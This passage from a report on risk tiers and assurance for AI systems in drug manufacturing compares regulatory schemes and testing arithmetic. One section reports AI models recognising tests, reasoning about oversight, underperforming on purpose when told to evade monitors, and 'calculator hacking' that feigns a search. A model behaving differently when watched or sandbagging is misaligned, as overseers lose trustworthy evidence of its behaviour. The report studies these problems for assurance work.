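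Other writers have credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reply that they never proposed one and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but doubts about whether the simulator was realistic and classified the results correctly had become more important.

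### Arguments, diverse defences and guards

Aircraft engineers get past these limits by understanding how a system works and why it should contain few faults, then using tests to support that case. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can yet understand a trained model well enough to do this. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they conclude that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, deliver "very low confidence". They say critical systems need different methods, not just more effort. This is a problem for any scheme whose top tier requires more of the same tests, since ten times the testing can't support a claim 1,000 times stronger.

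Bloomfield and Rushby's main alternative is to trust the AI less and rely on a guard, a simpler component, built and checked by conventional means, that limits what the AI can do. For the deviation agent, the guard might be a software lock that won't release a hold if the cold store's temperature log shows a reading above the limit. Engineers can check the lock thoroughly, and it works the same way however strangely the agent behaves. But a guard can enforce only rules that someone can write down, and no simple rule can detect whether a two-page assessment has left out an important fact. In other systems, such as self-driving cars, the guard may need AI to perceive what is happening. Bloomfield and Rushby would then put other guards around that one, with the simplest and best understood on the outside.

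Another defence is to use several different systems and compare their results. If two classifiers each miss one cracked vial in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But a hairline crack on wet glass is hard for any camera to detect. If the second classifier misses a tenth of the vials that the first one misses, the combined rate is one in 10,000. In a 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor describe, independently written programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. A later analysis of the same data estimated that a majority vote among three programs was still five to nine times more reliable than a single program, which is a useful gain but far less than the thousandfold improvement from unrelated misses in the vial example.

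Someone also has to explain why the tests, guards and other defences are enough together. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend an assurance case for this, a broader form of the safety cases that AI developers have started to write. In their version, anyone can attach a doubt to any step, and the case is finished only when the people writing it have answered each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk. The case shows which claims depend on weak tests, though it doesn't make those tests stronger.

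### Evidence from before and after release

The billion-hour argument assumes that the assessor knows only the test results. An assessor with good reasons to trust a system can require less testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and then sees n hours without a failure, can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. The assessor can also approve the system's use in stages. If the first year's fleet will run for 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough to start, and each year of failure-free service then supports the next. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that early users face more risk under this approach.

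This reply works much better for a guard than for a model. The tenfold gain depends on a well-founded belief that the system may have no faults at all, but the drug company already expects its classifier to miss some cracks. Regular updates also weaken the argument from experience, because last year's record comes from an earlier version of the model.

Expert confidence can carry less weight than it seems to. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that uncertainty about such claims is inevitable and examine what an expert's belief can support. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, the other 5% stands for a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as

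0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about one in 20. Nearly all of this comes from the expert's doubt, so lowering the claimed rate to one in a million would hardly change it. Better evidence that the expert is right would help far more.

Daniels and Tudor defend aviation's approach by pointing to its safety record. In nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of a passenger jet in service to software that failed to meet its requirements. In several accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. The record is impressive, but it comes from software with detailed written requirements, which a language model doesn't have.

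### Do higher levels produce fewer failures?

There is little evidence that stricter assurance levels produce software with fewer defects. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports that no public data show the defect rate of aviation software at level A, or how the rate differs between levels. He cites one study of software for a military transport aircraft, in which automated analysis of the code found no significant difference in anomalies between levels A and B. This is weak evidence against the levels, because A and B require nearly the same work and an anomaly in the code may never cause a failure in flight.

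Aviation's safety record doesn't settle the question either. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway point out that careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software, without the standard causing the safety. A standard that worked for older systems might also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what they could claim about software built to a given SIL.

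Daniels proposes an experiment in which teams would check the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects found for the effort spent. A company with many AI systems could collect similar data by recording serious errors, hours of checking and amount of use for each tier. It would have to compare systems that do similar tasks, because the top tier may contain the hardest ones. Until someone has such results, a high assurance level shows mainly that people did more checking.

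### When a model behaves differently under test

The sampling assumptions are harder to meet for advanced models than for a vial classifier. People ask a new model to do things they never asked of the old one, and companies connect it to new tools. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning discussed how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

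If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose a model behaves perfectly when it recognises a test and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. Testers run 3,000 tests, and the model recognises 99% of them. Only the other 30 tests measure its ordinary behaviour, and the chance of seeing no failure in them is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. The testers would probably conclude that the model misbehaves less than 0.1% of the time, when the true rate in use is close to 1%.

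Deliberate underperformance causes a similar error in tests of dangerous abilities, where testers take a poor score as reassuring. Running more of the same tests would only make them more confident in the wrong answer. Astra managed to underperform deliberately when testers told it to evade monitors.

### Simulating a release with past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to make tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, they graded real conversations in the same way to check their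 predictions. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The typical predicted rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the prediction might be 15 or about 7.

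The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past. Thirteen of the rates of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Where rates changed substantially, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about those cases, but they can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

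The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation software and the live product, so a larger sample would not have corrected it.

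The method can also miss very rare failures. By the rule of three, 700,000 replies without a failure would rule out rates above about one in 233,000. The researchers set a more cautious limit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 replies, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. They found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in the sample, so OpenAI still uses deliberate attacks and other targeted tests.

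Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and databases. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. When a separate model tried to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitator lacked these resources.

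Outside auditors usually lack access to private conversations, so the researchers repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but an auditor could still use the public data to roughly check a developer's claims.

The drug company could try the same idea on a smaller scale by having a new version of its assistant redraft assessments of past deviations. If experts found no serious errors in 1,000 suitable cases, the company could claim a serious error rate below about one in 330, provided that future deviations resemble the past ones.

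## A classifier, a fine-tuned model and an agent under every scheme

A drug company needs to know each system's tier before it can plan its testing. For the three invented systems, the tier depends on which scheme the company uses. System A is the classifier that ejects cracked vials, System B is the fine-tuned assistant that drafts deviation assessments, and System C is the agent that investigates deviations and places or lifts holds on batches.

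Only some of the schemes cover a medicines factory. The table marks schemes borrowed from another field as "logic only". Device rules cover only the clinical twins. All three twins here deal with suspected stroke, to keep the patient's condition the same in each column. One flags brain scans, one drafts a diagnosis from the doctor's notes, and one searches the patient's records and orders tests.

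| Scheme | Scope | A: vial classifier | B: drafting assistant | C: deviation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMP 5 category | Applies, as guidance | 5 | 5 | 5, or 4 if bought and only configured |
| ISPE maturity model (2022) | Applies, as a proposal | Level III | Level III | Level III |
| Draft Annex 22 (July 2025) | Would apply once final | Allowed, with full evidence | Excluded if the use is critical | Excluded |
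| FDA process risk | Logic only | High | Disputed | High for lifting holds |
| IMDRF matrix | Clinical twins | III | II or III | III or IV |
| FDA device class | Clinical twins | II | Possibly not a device | A device, class unsettled |
| EU device class, under the guidance | Clinical twins | IIb | IIa or IIb | IIb or III |
| EASA AI level | Logic only | 2A or 3B | 1B | 2B or 3A |
| Aviation assurance level | Logic only | B or A | A | A |
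| Frontier thresholds | Bind the model's developer | No answer | Depends on the base model | Depends on the base model |

Two rows may change soon because Annex 22 is still a draft and OpenAI plans to change the April 2025 framework that the frontier row is partly based on.

### The disputed entries

The vial classifier fits AI Level 2A if an operator watches the line and can stop it, and is closer to 3B if nobody does. Its assurance level depends on how many vials one fault affects. A single missed crack could kill one patient, which aviation engineers would call hazardous (level B), while a broken lamp might let through every cracked vial in a batch (level A). EASA does not yet accept AI at assurance level A or B, so the classifier would fail in aviation even though it fits draft Annex 22 better than the other two systems do. The company could reply that a leak tester further down the line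 catches cracked vials, but it would then need evidence that the tester does so.

Most of the drafting assistant's entries depend on how much the reviewer relies on it. If the reviewer investigates independently and uses the draft only to save typing, the use is probably neither critical under Annex 22 nor high-risk by the FDA's logic. The company has an interest in reporting low reliance, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies may try to game definitions and thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden. The Annex 22 entry would also change if the final text judged models by their use, which GMP Publishing reports many stakeholders want.

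The assistant's clinical counterpart might qualify for the US exemption for decision support, but a doctor treating a stroke may have little time to check the basis of each suggestion.

The agent is harder to place because several schemes are written for software that gives its output to a person. Under the IMDRF matrix, the clinical agent is in Category III if choosing the next test counts only as driving care, but it arguably belongs in Category IV because it places the order itself. It also fits poorly into the US exemption because it acts as well as advises. In the factory, the company could apply the FDA's logic to each function separately and rate a record search much lower than lifting a hold. The agent's AI level is 2B if a person can step in on any action, or 3A if a person can only override it after an alert.

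### Agreements, reversals and blanks

The GAMP categories and the maturity model can't rank the three systems, because all three can get the same label. A company using GAMP would have to rank them by its separate assessment of risks to patients and products.

The agent ranks highest, or ties for highest, in nearly every row with an answer. This agreement is useful because the schemes start from quite different properties. The exception is EASA's AI level, where an unattended vial line could outrank a supervised agent.

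The schemes rank the classifier and the assistant differently. The FDA's logic, the device classes and EASA's AI levels put the classifier above the assistant or level with it, mainly because a person stands between the assistant and any harm. Draft Annex 22 allows the classifier but would exclude the assistant from critical work because of its model type. This exclusion differs from a higher tier because no amount of testing would get the assistant in. A company that followed Annex 22 would spend its testing budget on the classifier and drop the assistant, while one that followed the FDA's logic could keep both.

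Another reversal comes from the number of people one mistake can reach. A single misleading draft can lead to the release of a whole batch, whereas an isolated missed crack reaches one patient, so the assistant ranks at least as high as the classifier on severity. A scheme based on autonomy alone would never show this. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at every step up in autonomy, and presents this as a design requirement, not a proven result. Under that rule, the assistant would always get the least testing of the three.

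Frontier thresholds do not apply to the classifier, a small model that can only sort photographs. For the fine-tuned model and the agent, they rate the base model. If the agent ran on Astra, OpenAI would have rated its base model Critical for cybersecurity, but that rating would not show whether the agent can tell a damaged batch from a good one.

### Four suspected gaps

A general-purpose model can be far below every frontier threshold and still do serious damage in a particular job. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it meets five conditions. One is that the harm is "net new", meaning people could not have caused it at that scale or cost without advanced AI. Manufacturers released contaminated medicines long before AI, so harm from contaminated medicines might not qualify even if it killed thousands. Anthropic limits its policy to threats such as the destabilisation of global systems.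 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research as the risks Amazon's framework covers.

Sector rules already close much of this gap. A drug manufacturer is responsible for its batches whatever model it uses, and device rules cover the clinical twins. The gap remains where no sector rule applies, as with a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

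The company using a model may also not receive the developer's evidence. Draft Annex 22 would require a manufacturer to have and review the documentation for a model, whether it trained the model itself or bought it. The manufacturer can't force a supplier to hand over its test results, though it can refuse to buy. The EU's AI Act helps by requiring most providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and can't do.

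These rules transfer existing documents but can't supply evidence that nobody has produced. Drapeau points out that claiming a system can find and summarise old deviations is different from claiming it can work out the cause of a new one, even with the same model and records. Fine-tuning leaves more evidence missing. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no further safeguards when OpenAI fine-tunes one of its own models that was below the High threshold, unless the company has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. That is reasonable for a policy about weapons and hacking, but it doesn't establish whether a fine-tuned assistant still reports awkward facts, so the drug company has to find that out itself.

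The next suspected gap concerns combinations of tools. Suppose one tool copies temperatures into a summary, another proposes a risk rating from it, and a script closes every deviation rated low. Each tool looks low-risk alone, but together they can close a serious deviation without anyone having opened the temperature log.

Aviation engineers avoid this problem by assessing the functions of the whole aircraft before assigning levels to its parts. PIC/S recognises in draft Annex 22 that one application may contain several models, and the draft's change control covers the whole process. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares frontier policies with general risk standards, notes that under ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk, organisations should consider how several risks combine or follow one another. A company that classifies each tool separately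 under a GAMP category could easily overlook these rules.

Drapeau offers a good model for testing tools in combination. Makers of sterile drugs run the filling process with a microbial growth medium instead of the drug, using the real room, equipment and operators. The run passes or fails as a whole, and he has seen one fail because of an operator's technique. The drug company could likewise send invented deviations through all three tools and see which ones the script closes.

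Finally, an agent may gain permissions without anyone reconsidering its tier. Change control should catch this. OpenAI's framework similarly requires a new assessment if new features or fine-tuning access make the old one inapplicable, though this duty falls on OpenAI, not its customers. But people may not recognise that a change has happened. For example, an administrator could let the agent release batches by adding its account to a group with that permission, without changing any file in the validated system.

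*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, in which an organisation records the autonomy it allows an agent, from level 1 to level 5, separately from what the agent can do. At level 3 the agent acts under supervision and people can interrupt it and reverse its actions, while at level 4 it completes open-ended work by itself within fixed limits. With this record, someone has to take responsibility for any decision to increase the agent's permissions. The remedy works only if the access-control software refuses any permission above the recorded level.

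### One shared scale or separate schemes

If two organisations describe the same agent differently, they can't learn much from each other's test results or accidents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes that banks describe every deployment on four scales: how much the agent does alone, where it may work, what it may do and what contains it. A supplier's certificate would not be enough to place a deployment on these scales, because the same product can have different limits at different banks.

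Shared thresholds could also ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic cites. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research. It cites METR's finding that 9 of 12 published policies had capability thresholds and 8 had conditions for halting development. Feakins and colleagues think safety integrity levels could serve as a model, though they mention long-standing reservations about them.

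The label AAL has different meanings in two of the schemes. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses AAL-1 to AAL-4 for how confident auditors are in their conclusions about a company, and a 4 means a very searching inspection. *Separating Capability from Permission* uses AAL for how much autonomy an agent is allowed, so a 4 means a great deal of freedom.

Shared numbers are no easier. For an aircraft that flew all year, aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would be

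8,760 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year

According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. The aviation figure is between the two, but this doesn't mean aircraft are riskier or safer than reactors, because the figure covers one type of failure that might kill hundreds of people, and an aircraft can fail in many ways. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the FDA instead considers the chance of a malfunction, the chance that a malfunction harms a patient and the number of patients exposed, and concludes that no single approach fits every industry.

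*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes a compromise in which general standards define methods and vocabulary, such as how to measure a miss rate, and each sector decides what rate is acceptable. A rate tolerable for moderating online posts could be far too high for diagnosis. This seems the best arrangement because sectors could exchange evidence without having to agree on how much risk to accept.

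Published crosswalks, which match the terms or duties of one scheme with those of another, show what converting between schemes would involve. In the most useful one, Ziosi and colleagues (2025) compare the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. They found that the companies rarely link a threshold to how likely or severe a harm is. It is also unclear whether two thresholds in the same policy, such as those for weapons and for automated research, represent equal risk. These two problems rule out a simple conversion table in which OpenAI's "High" equals, say, device Class II.

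AI developers' practice could also improve general risk standards, which rarely include proportionate steps like the one Anthropic and Microsoft use. Both start with a quick assessment and examine a model more deeply only if it shows warning signs. Under ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, a manufacturer may reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically assessing how the differences could affect hazards. The same condition would suit a drug company that wanted to reuse an AI developer's tests.

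Other crosswalks are narrower. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026) uses examples and decision pathways to explain how the EU's medical device and AI rules fit together. OpenAI (2026) maps its own practices to the AI Act's code of practice and to California's law on frontier models. Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for features that the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries share. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four duties that recur in US and foreign rules for frontier developers, including a safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. These duties concern the model, so they would help the drug company mainly when it chooses a supplier. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues accept that crosswalks help organisations deal with overlapping rules, but say considerable uncertainty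 remains about what each organisation has to cover.

### A candidate procedure

The following procedure is this report's own construction. No regulator has adopted it and nobody has tested it.

1. Find the worst credible action. List what the system can do, what it can lead people to do, and what happens if it fails to act when people rely on it. Assume that nobody approves the action. Score it 1 if little is lost, 2 for costly waste or delay without injury, 3 for serious harm to one or a few people, and 4 for serious harm to many.
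2. Subtract one if people can reliably undo the action before it does harm, or if tests show that human review or another independent check catches at least 90% of serious errors. Never subtract more than one in total, because undoing an error and catching it in review both depend on someone noticing it. The result is the tier.
3. Add evidence for configurability. For each thing that people can change, such as a prompt, a tool or the training data, test what the change could affect. This adds work but leaves the tier alone.
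4. Check the base model's capability status. If it has reached a developer's threshold, find out which safeguards come with it and whether they still work in this setting. A model below every threshold earns no reduction.
5. Set triggers for reclassification: a new permission, use, model version or connection to another system, a serious error, or a change in how people review the output.

Tier 1 needs a supplier check and a short test. Tier 2 needs tests on representative cases with pass marks set in advance. Tier 3 adds subgroup tests and monitoring. Tier 4 adds independent assessors, deliberate attacks and a conventional guard on the worst action, where engineers can build one.

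A reviewer who catches 29 out of 29 planted errors supports the 90% claim with 95% confidence, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. The test is strict, because a reviewer who catches 95% of errors would pass it only about 23% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of planted errors required to 46. A reviewer may be good at spotting invented references and bad at spotting omissions, so the company should test each kind of error separately.

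| System | Worst credible action | Score | Subtract | Tier | One changed fact | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A broken lamp lets every cracked vial in a batch through | 4 | 1, because hourly checks find the fault before the vials leave | 3 | The company drops the hourly checks | 4 |
| B | A draft leaves out a fact, and a damaged batch is released | 4 | 0, because nobody has tested the reviewers | 4 | Reviewers catch 29 of 29 planted errors | 3 |
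| C | The agent lifts the hold on a defective batch | 4 | 0 | 4 | The agent loses permission to lift holds | 2 |

The vial classifier's result assumes that the line sends known cracked vials past the camera every hour and holds that hour's production until all the test vials have been ejected. The classifier can still miss isolated cracked vials, which could reach patients one at a time. That alone would score 3, so Tier 3 fits.

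The drafting assistant starts in a higher tier than the classifier, as it does under draft Annex 22, but here the reason is that the company has no evidence yet that its reviewers catch bad drafts. It can get that evidence with a fairly small experiment. Ali and colleagues' formula would be more lenient. The assistant scores 1 for autonomy, because people edit its work, and 4 for consequence, the highest score. The result is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3 regardless of how well the reviewers catch bad drafts.

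Removing one permission moves the agent down two tiers. Its worst remaining action is a mistaken hold on a scarce medicine, which scores 3 because it could seriously harm a few patients. A person can lift the hold the same day, so the agent is in Tier 2. If the company instead kept the permission and added a tested approval step, the agent would drop only to Tier 3. That difference seems right, because a reviewer could mistakenly approve a harmful action that the agent couldn't take without the permission.

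Tier 2 also assumes that investigators still assess every deviation themselves. If they come to rely on the agent to place holds, a defective batch could be released if the agent misses one, and the score returns to 4. This could happen without any change to the software, so the triggers include changes in how people work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* cites research in which supervisors of a competent automated system become slow, disengaged and quick to approve, so the company should repeat the planted-error test at intervals. Drapeau would also repeat it for a new reviewer or a new version of the system, because he regards a person as qualified only for a particular system, version and use.

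Moving the agent onto Astra would not change its tier, but step 4 would then require the company to isolate the agent from the factory's control network and test for interruptions by OpenAI's monitors.

The procedure has some weaknesses. A maker of injectable drugs would score many of its systems 4, so the top tiers could become crowded. The scores also don't reflect how often a system acts, so an agent that lifts one hold a year gets the same tier as one that lifts 50 a day. Project teams will be tempted to understate the worst credible action, so someone outside the project should do the scoring.
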